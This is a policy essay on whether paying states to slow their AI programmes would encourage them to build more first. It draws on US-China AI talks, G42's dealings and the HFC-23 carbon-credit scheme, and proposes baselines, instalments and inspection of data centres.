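The UAE had other things to trade. In March 2025 it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It had cheap energy and plenty of land for data centres, and American companies wanted the business. Such attractions explain why Saudi Arabia received the same number of chips on the same day, although its company Humain had no comparable history of cutting ties with China.

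The most likely explanation is that G42's Chinese ties attracted Washington's attention, pressure ended them, and money and politics secured the American chips. Nothing suggests that G42 formed the ties in order to trade them away; Chinese suppliers were cheap and willing, which was reason enough to use them. But the UAE may still have leverage after giving up the ties, because it could go back to Huawei if American chips stopped coming.

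The bargain also increased the UAE's computing power, so G42's story reassures a worried provider about China's influence but not about the pace of AI development. Other governments may conclude from it that they should show an interest in Chinese equipment, which is much easier than building a frontier model. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's AI chips. The statement was withdrawn within a day, but David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already cited the announcement as proof that the United States needed to sell its chips more freely.

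Anyone who copies G42 may also find that the reward does not last. On the day Trump made his remark about China making its own chips, he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he means it, the UAE could lose some of what it gained by changing suppliers.

### Talks without an offer

The United States and China have not yet taken up payments for slowing AI in their diplomacy. Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing frontier AI development set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and only the third requires anything from China.

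Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested to Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The prize would be a kind of reward for restraint, but neither government can promise it to the other.

Both governments rejected a slowdown within days. On September 14 Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), people in China saw the calls to slow down as an American attempt to stay ahead.

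Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed on something much smaller, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, though the White House promised another exchange by November and Beijing promised one in November.

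Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations allowed. He thought talks were difficult because China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

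Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in early November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for keeping human judgment in command of AI. He also said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi.

The two leaders met there for an hour on November 19. Afterwards Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's official news agency did report that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It isn't clear whether the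 dialogue held the formal session both governments had promised.

Nobody has reported that the United States or China offered the other a benefit for slowing down, though they were bargaining over many other things. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and a trade truce until January 10, 2027. Either government could add AI restraint to such a list, but so far neither has. When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China while trying to win, he called the two matters "very different" and said the United States had to stay ahead.

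An American slowdown might also reduce what Washington would pay for a Chinese one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from and might fall back by about six months too. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies more safely than many people think, without an agreement with China.

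If that is right, a continuing Chinese programme would harm the United States less than it seems, and the largest payment that would make sense is smaller too. But the estimate depends on how much Chinese developers borrow, which outsiders can only infer. According to the article, other kinds of slowdown, such as limits on American companies' computing power, would reduce the United States' lead.

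### What governments give as their reasons

Governments usually say they invest in AI for growth, security and independence. China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. The UAE's strategy for 2031 lists aims such as a good reputation, competitive industries and better public services. In his January 2025 action plan for the British government, Matt Clifford recommended a new unit to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI.

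Some governments come closer to talking about bargaining power. One aim of Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy is to make Japanese technology indispensable to other countries, so that they would hesitate to cut Japan off. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that a country negotiating alone with a dominant power negotiates from weakness. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between such powers and giant technology companies.

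Both governments proposed building AI so that they would be harder to ignore or coerce. A country has to keep its technology for that, so neither proposed building AI in order to give it up.

Public strategies are also unlikely to reveal the motive. A government hoping to be paid for restraint would want the other side to think it was serious about building, and publishing a plan to sell its restraint would ruin that impression. Japan's Prime Minister Sato, for example, made his most direct remark about nuclear weapons in private.

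### Are the rewards too small to matter?

The objection to buyouts assumes that a payment could change how fast a state builds, but AI may be worth so much that any realistic payment would be trivial. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump has said "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term for AI, and that he would accept reasonable regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The reactors that the United States promised North Korea in 1994 were worth $4 billion. A leader who believes trillions are at stake is unlikely to build a data centre just to be paid a sum like that.

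Military competition gives a stronger reason to doubt that payments would work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) considered what follows if the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Each state would then see a rival's success as a threat to its survival, and no amount of money would make up for that. But they argued that these states would also prefer mutual restraint to a race, because a race risks war and loss of control of the technology. Each would race only if it expected the other to. On this view, China would stop without payment if the United States stopped too and could prove it, and no cash offer would be large enough to replace that proof.

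Suppose a great power can build a group of data centres for $100 billion and expects them to be worth $150 billion. It also thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a future buyout that would pay it $20 billion more than the data centres are worth. That chance adds $5 billion to their expected value, but the great power would have built them anyway because they were already expected to be worth more than they cost.

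Now suppose a middle power can build a smaller group for $5 billion but expects them to be worth only $4 billion. It sees the same chance of a buyout, which would pay $6 billion more than they are worth. That chance adds $1.5 billion to their expected value, bringing it to $5.5 billion, so the middle power builds a group it would not otherwise have built.

Many national AI programmes could be in this position. A government that trains its own model has to compete with better ones from American and Chinese companies, some free to download. It may still want a model for its own language or armed forces, but the business case is often weak.

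The doubt is also weaker for great powers than the example suggests. A state keeps building data centres until the next one is barely worthwhile, rather than stopping at those that return 50% more than they cost. A small extra reward could then persuade it to build another, unless some other limit has already stopped it, as with a state that is building as fast as it can. China is short of chips, but partly by choice, since it has kept hundreds of thousands of them waiting in Hong Kong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also argue, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, which would leave it room to speed up.

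The effect on a great power would probably be small compared with its whole programme, but 1 percent of an enormous programme can still include more computing power than a middle power would ever build.

One problem with the reply about middle powers is that a programme too weak to pay for itself may also be too weak to frighten a provider into paying. The incentive would then be strongest for a state with a cheap way to cause alarm, such as letting Chinese companies rent advanced chips in its data centres. So far the United States has dealt with that threat by tightening export rules. As long as middle powers depend on American chips, refusing to sell to them costs Washington less than paying them would.

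That could change if other countries learned to make good chips. Barnett thinks restraint would become harder to arrange if AI development spread to more countries, because there would be more governments to appease.

The two views lead to different expectations about what states will do if somebody starts offering buyouts.

| What to watch | If the returns to AI drive building | If the hope of payment drives it |
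|---|---|---|
| When spending rises | After technical breakthroughs or falls in cost | After an offer, or after a similar state gets paid |
| What the state builds | Whatever earns money or helps its armed forces | Whatever worries the provider and is easy to count |
| Which states speed up | Those with the best business case | Those with weak business cases and a good chance of an offer |
| What happens if offers stop | Very little | States cancel or shrink their plans |

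None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A state may spend more after an offer because it learned from the offer that AI was valuable, and it may shrink its plans because it ran out of money. The most useful test would compare countries with similar wealth, energy and engineers, only some of which could expect an offer. For example, if a provider announced that it would pay only states outside its alliances, and programmes in those states then grew faster than programmes in allied states, returns to AI would not explain the difference well.

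Even then, measurement would be a problem. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so researchers would have to rely on chips, electricity and budgets. Budget papers could be the most revealing. If a finance ministry approved a data centre it expected to lose money, and listed foreign concessions among the benefits, that would come close to a documented case of a state expanding its AI programme to win concessions.

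## Setting terms so that speeding up earns nothing

There are good records of factories that appear to have produced more of a harmful gas because a UN scheme paid them to destroy it, though nobody has found budget papers showing that a government built data centres in the hope of being paid to close them.

### When waste earned more than the product

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries could meet part of their climate targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide a project kept out of the air, or for the amount of another gas that would cause the same warming.

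Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. It is such a powerful greenhouse gas that a factory earned 11,700 credits for destroying one tonne. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) puts the cost of the equipment at about $13.6 million, plus about $35,000 a year to run it. By July 2015, 19 HFC-23 projects had earned about 540 million credits, a third of all CDM credits issued. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008.

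A factory that produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 could earn 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant, worth $3,510 at $10 a credit. In 2008 the refrigerant sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan a tonne, or about $1,150. Host governments taxed away some of the profit, but without that tax a factory could have thrown the refrigerant away and still made money.

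CDM officials foresaw the danger and set two caps, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes. A factory could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its best year between 2000 and 2004. It could also claim no more HFC-23 waste per tonne of HCFC-22 than in its cleanest year of that period, and never more than 3 percent. A factory needed at least three years of production in that period to qualify, so nobody could build a new one to collect credits.

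Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found in the projects' own data that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits. The credit rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to tighten the rules, describes the same pattern in individual factories. One in Changshu, China, produced only 1.1 percent waste when it had used up its allowance, but kept its waste above its cap when it could earn credits. Another made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year. The CDM's panel counted twelve factories that stopped at the limit.

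The comparison of waste rates with and without credits relies on only two factories, because the others could earn at least some credits in every reporting period. The panel also noted that waste rates vary with the age of the catalyst and how hard a factory is running. But it is unlikely that twelve factories would run out of customers just as they ran out of credits.

Russia provides stronger evidence, because some of its factories stopped using the caps partway through. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialised countries. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) describe a study by two of them. Two Russian projects followed the CDM's safeguards until June 2011, then switched to calculations without them, backdated to January 2010. In the quarter they switched, their waste jumped to levels they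 had never reached before. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of product, and very little from making more of the product.

A third project, which never used the safeguards, also produced much more waste once it could earn credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that at one plant, waste of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from a historical rate of 2 percent to 16.9 percent. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28 to 33 million excess credits were issued, or 66 to 79 percent of the credits for the periods without safeguards. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying that the researchers couldn't prove fraud. But the timing they documented is hard to explain without the credits.

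The CDM may still have been a fair bargain overall. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that the factories probably destroyed almost enough uncredited waste to offset the excess credits. A provider could similarly get good value on average from AI buyouts, even if they encouraged some recipients to build more. But the factories burned the extra gas soon after making it, whereas an AI system built for a buyout would stay dangerous until the deal closed.

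The CDM suspended its crediting method in 2010. In May 2011 its panel proposed lowering the 3 percent ceiling to 1 or 1.4 percent, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011). That November the CDM's board cut the credits it would allow by two-thirds, according to *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), a press release from EIA, an environmental campaign group that thought the cut far too small. At a ceiling of 1 percent and $10 a credit, a factory could still earn $1,170 per tonne of refrigerant, about the refrigerant's own price in 2008. Carbon Market Watch had asked for a ceiling of 0.2 percent, which would have brought in $234 per tonne. No factory could reduce its waste to that level by adjusting its process, so none would have gained by producing more waste per tonne.

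### Pay for what existed before the offer

A baseline is the level of activity from which a provider measures restraint to decide how much to pay. If the provider uses the recipient's level on a date before anyone expected an offer, nothing the recipient builds later can raise the payment. In the three-level example, a recipient that was at level 0 on that date would get 4 whatever it built afterwards. Climbing to level 2 would cost it 9 and would not increase its payment.

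The baseline's cut-off date has to be early, because a later date makes it harder to tell whether a state sped up for ordinary reasons or to earn a larger payment. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism based its caps on production up to 2004, seven years after the protocol had created the carbon credits. Carbon Pulse reports that some factories raised their output during the years that counted towards the baseline. Chinese demand for refrigerants was growing quickly at the time, so the factories may have had ordinary reasons.

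An early date has a drawback too, because the baseline soon becomes outdated. The CDM's rules assumed that factories would go on producing waste at their old rates for up to 21 years, although the technology was improving. AI changes much faster. A state that was at level 0 three years ago may have reached level 1 for ordinary commercial reasons. Its programme is now worth 5, so it will refuse an offer of 4, and the provider loses a deal that both sides would have wanted.

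The provider could update the baseline, but recipients who expect this have a reason to build before the next update. It could also base payments on the growth a recipient would have had without a deal, but the recipient would then have a reason to announce plans for enormous growth, which is even cheaper than building.

States that start building after the baseline date are another problem. The CDM's rules kept new factories from earning credits, which left them with no reward for destroying their waste. *Approaches for AM0001*, by the CDM Methodologies Panel, describes a compromise that the CDM's board later asked about. A factory could claim waste at a higher rate, such as 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, if waste from production lines outside the scheme was also burned. An AI provider could similarly pay a regional group of states more if none of its members started a programme. That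 would give neighbours a reason to restrain each other, although they might argue about who deserved the money.

### Offer everyone the same amount

A fixed reward requires no records of past activity. If the provider offers 4 at every level, and the recipient believes it will never offer more, the recipient does best to stay at level 0. At level 2 it would have spent 9 on a programme worth 9, and it wouldn't give up that programme for 4.

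But if the recipient reaches level 2 anyway, the provider would rather pay 14.5 than lose 20, so it has a reason to abandon its fixed offer.

| What the recipient does | Its net result if the provider never pays more than 4 | Its net result if the provider gives in and splits the joint gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at level 0 and accepts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Climbs to level 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Climbs to level 2 | 0 | 5.5 |

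The recipient climbs to level 2 only if it thinks the chance of the provider giving in is above 8/11, or about 73 percent. It will therefore stay put if it sees at least a 27 percent chance that the provider will refuse to pay more. With a fixed offer of 5, a chance of about 9 percent would be enough, so a provider with little credibility can compensate by offering somewhat more.

A single price is also wasteful if recipients are very different. Suppose nine states are at level 0 and a tenth has already reached level 2. If the provider offers each state 4, the nine accept, which costs it 36 and prevents losses of 54, but the tenth refuses. To persuade the tenth, the provider would have to offer all ten at least 9, for a total of at least 90, but it would lose only 74 if all ten programmes continued. So a provider that also wants to pay strong states needs more than one price. It can still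 avoid rewarding new building if it sets each state's price by what that state had on the baseline date.

### Making a refusal believable

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) explains the factories' behaviour with a similar game. A developer decides whether to start a polluting project that would make money only with credits. The CDM's board then decides whether to issue them. The board would prefer that the project never started, and may have announced that it would refuse the credits. But once the factory is running, refusing them means the waste goes into the air. So the board would issue them, and the developer, expecting this, starts the project.

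In this game the board knows exactly what would have happened without credits, so better baseline data wouldn't solve the problem. Calel also doubted that repeating the game would help. Refusing credits a few times could discourage bad projects only if developers responded to the refusals, and they do better by always building. Developers who weren't sure whether the board was tough might behave differently, as in the chain-store models.

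He thought the board was unlikely to be able to commit itself to issuing fewer credits for HFC-23, but four months later it cut them by two-thirds. The board could do this because the factories had already paid for their equipment. Running it cost less than $0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so they would go on destroying the gas for much less money. An AI provider can't count on this. A level-2 programme is still worth 9 to its owner after the cost of building has been paid, and the owner won't close it for less.

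One remedy is to penalise the provider for breaking its word. If the provider lost an extra 3 by raising its offer above 4, perhaps through a political scandal or a penalty written into law, there would be less joint gain to split at level 2. The price would fall from 14.5 to 13, and the recipient would net 4, the same as if it had stayed at level 0. If the provider lost more than 3, the recipient would do worse by climbing than by staying at level 0.

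The more the provider fears a faster programme, the larger the penalty has to be. If a level-2 programme would cost the provider 40 instead of 20, the penalty would have to be 23. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty with American promises not to use powerful AI against other states. The United States would have to lose more by breaking such a promise than it gained, and the gains could be enormous. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A promise not to pay an adversary more may be easier to keep, because many voters would gladly punish a leader who broke it.

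The provider could also promise that if it ever pays one state more, it will pay every other state the same. If nine states have accepted 4, raising the price to 14.5 for a tenth would then cost an extra 94.5 in payments to the other nine. No single programme in the example is frightening enough to justify that. But the provider could get around the promise by selling the tenth state cheap weapons or lowering tariffs on its exports, and a clever recipient would expect this.

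A refusal is most convincing when the provider has a good alternative to paying. Suppose it could spend 5 on cyber defences to reduce its loss from a level-2 programme to 8. It would then pay at most 13 to end the programme. The price under an equal split would be 11, and the recipient would net only 2 by climbing. The European Union used similar reasoning when it banned HFC-23 credits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) explained that most of the factories were in countries able to pay for destroying the gas themselves, and that past profits should cover it. The Commission adopted the ban in June 2011, and it took effect in January 2013.

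Calel suggested that, if none of this works, a multilateral fund could pay for the destruction directly, which would take the decision away from the market in credits. A fund for AI could pay a state's costs of stopping, such as wages and broken contracts, regardless of how frightened other states are. That would keep the recipient's bargaining share low. But states with valuable programmes would want more than their costs, and a frightened provider could still add its own money.

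### Hold positions still during the talks

A standstill like the one in the 1986 trade talks would prevent a recipient from using two years of negotiations to complete a two-year build-up. To avoid arguments about motives, an AI standstill should limit things that inspectors can count, such as new data centres above a certain size.

A standstill would need precise rules, for example on whether China would break it by bringing the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong into the mainland. The chips already exist and belong to Chinese companies, but bringing them in would make Chinese developers stronger. A standstill that limited training runs but allowed chip purchases would have a bigger gap, because both sides could sign it, buy chips for two years and arrive at the final talks with much more computing power.

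The recipient will also ask what the provider has to stop. If only the recipient stops, it falls further behind every month, and the provider has less reason to pay it. If both stop, the provider gives up some of its own progress before it has a deal, which the Trump administration currently shows no interest in doing.

A standstill can also encourage delay, because the provider may be in no hurry to pay once the recipient's programme has stopped growing. A fixed end date would put pressure on both sides, but the recipient would also know when it could resume building. If governments know that a standstill will begin in March, they have a reason to finish their data centres in February. The provider can remove that reason by announcing that only what existed the previous year will count towards the price.

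### Pay for each verified period

Instalments discourage a recipient from building again after it signs, but they don't stop it from building beforehand. If it can still build first and sell for 14.5, it will collect instalments of about 1.45 a year at 10 percent interest, instead of 0.4.

The working paper *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) explains why many payments can succeed where a single large one fails. In its model, a strong country threatens a weaker one with war, and no court can enforce a promise between them. If the weaker country pays a lump sum for peace, the stronger one can take the money and make the same threat again, unless the payment has made war less attractive.

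A steady stream of payments gives the stronger country something to lose, so it keeps the peace as long as the payments still to come are worth more to it than a war. The weaker country keeps paying if the payments cost it less than it expects to lose in a war and it believes that paying less would start one. Schwarz and Sonin point out that some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly contributions.

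In an AI buyout, the recipient can threaten to restart its programme. The provider keeps paying if the instalments cost less than the programme would and it believes the recipient would restart. The recipient may therefore want to keep some of its laboratories and engineers, or to be paid in technology.

Schwarz and Sonin found that a suitable stream of payments always exists if both countries are indifferent to risk, even if the payments make the stronger country stronger still. If the countries are risk-averse, it may not exist, because the weaker one may be too afraid of being wiped out to keep paying a country that is growing stronger. This is another reason to be wary of using chips to pay states to slow their AI programmes.

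Instalments can also invite a new kind of blackmail. If a stronger country can only make an all-or-nothing threat, the weaker country can often ignore it, knowing that carrying it out would hurt both sides. Schwarz and Sonin show that the stronger country gains far more bargaining power if it can take small, visible steps that each carry some risk of war. AI makes small steps easy. A recipient could start up one idle data centre and ask for a slightly larger payment, and the paying state would be reluctant to end the whole deal over one building.

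The provider therefore needs a mild penalty for minor breaches. It could pay quarterly, after inspectors have confirmed restraint, and reduce the next payment in proportion to how much work the recipient has restarted. In Gan's model, yearly inspections would be too slow two years into a pause, because the follower could pass one and catch up before the next.

### Punish acceleration

The recipient in the three-level example gains only 1.5 by climbing, so a penalty of 2, such as the loss of some trade or access to foreign chips, would stop it if the penalty were sure to follow. If the provider noticed the climb only 30 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be more than 5.

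The provider may also be unwilling to impose the penalty, because by then it wants a deal badly and sanctions make one harder to reach. The recipient may expect the provider to lift any sanctions as part of the settlement, much as the United States allowed sales of the H20 again three months after stopping them.

A threat to keep a deposit is more credible, because the provider loses nothing by carrying it out. Suppose the recipient hands 2 to a neutral bank when talks begin and gets it back only if it hasn't sped up. Speeding up would then leave it with 3.5 instead of 5.5, less than the 4 it could have had at level 0. But the recipient will worry that the provider might invent a breach, and a government that distrusts its rival may refuse to pay a deposit. An independent judge would help if the two sides could agree on one.

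Penalties have two further drawbacks. Ordinary growth in a state's AI industry can look like a build-up, so the provider may punish a state that never thought about being paid. States that expect punishment also have a reason to hide what they are building. If they manage to hide it, the provider can no longer rely on the baseline, instalments or standstill, which all depend on knowing what the recipient has.

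### What inspectors would need to see

The provider should set the price from old records and use new measurements only to check that the recipient is keeping its promise. The CDM let current waste raise a factory's payment until it reached the cap, and many factories deliberately produced enough waste to reach it. Similarly, states would buy chips if a provider paid according to the number they owned on the day of signing, but they would have a reason to buy fewer if it counted those chips only to check for breaches.

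Chips are probably the easiest part of an AI programme to count. They come from a few suppliers, and large groups of them need special buildings and a lot of electricity. Gan describes "Plan A", in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

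Large training runs are harder to check, because the same chips can train new models or run existing ones for customers. Plan A would allow training only in audited data centres, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A country could still train models on undeclared chips. Inspectors could look for these by comparing purchase records with the chips they find, but a country that makes its own chips controls many of those records.

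Inspectors would learn less from counting research staff. They could ask for payrolls and interview people, but a government could move its best researchers to a university or call their work something else. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, since a better training method can fit in a short document and may need only small experiments. Plan A proposes making research transparent. But open research also spreads ideas, and a provider that pays to keep its lead might not want to publish its methods.

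Measurement can go wrong even with a single gas. In Russia, one auditing firm confirmed documents stating that two factories had burned some of their HFC-23 before the projects began. Another firm later confirmed revised documents stating that they had burned none. Kollmuss and colleagues note that the second firm also missed reports in which factories burned more gas than they had produced. Host countries approved their own projects under this scheme, and Yeo reports that 97 percent of the credits had no international oversight. A provider shouldn't let the recipient choose or supervise the inspectors.

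Gan estimates how long inspections could sustain an agreement to pause. In his model, neither side is paid, but both gain from a pause because it reduces the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs no more than either side gains. As computing power grows, a side that cheated could catch up faster, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring.

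| Assumption in Gan's example | How long both sides can keep to the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's 60-month pause would need much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes, or slower growth in computing power. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. They suggest that a provider might sometimes buy more restraint by paying for better inspection than by rewarding the recipient more. Payments would also increase the recipient's gain from staying in the agreement, but reduce the provider's.

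### When inspection is the obstacle

A state may refuse inspection even if it intends to keep its promise. Andrew Coe, who worked on the nuclear bargaining models with Bas, argued with Jane Vaynman in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security by revealing where its hidden weapons could be attacked.

Suppose inspectors must visit at least 60 percent of a country's large data centres to have a good chance of catching a secret project, but the country's generals think that foreigners who saw more than 40 percent would know enough to sabotage the whole network. No inspection plan can meet both requirements, so there is no deal, although both sides would prefer one. If better instruments cut the share inspectors must visit to 30 percent, a deal would become possible.

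The conflict could be severe in AI. An inspector who checks what a group of chips is doing may see military work or valuable research, and might help someone steal a model. The same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army. Gan's model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not this danger, so the true limits on an agreement may be tighter than his figures.

A buyout gives the recipient another reason to refuse inspections. If inspectors learned enough to let the provider sabotage any new attempt to speed up, the recipient could no longer threaten one, and the provider could stop its yearly payments. The recipient might therefore demand the money before it admits inspectors, while the provider wants inspections first.

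The provider and the recipient could start with checks that reveal little. Electricity meters and satellite pictures can show whether a data centre has grown without showing what it computes. Inspectors from a third country could examine the chips and report only whether the recipient had kept to its limits. The provider should keep the first payments small, because these checks would give it less certainty, and could pay more as the recipient allowed closer ones.
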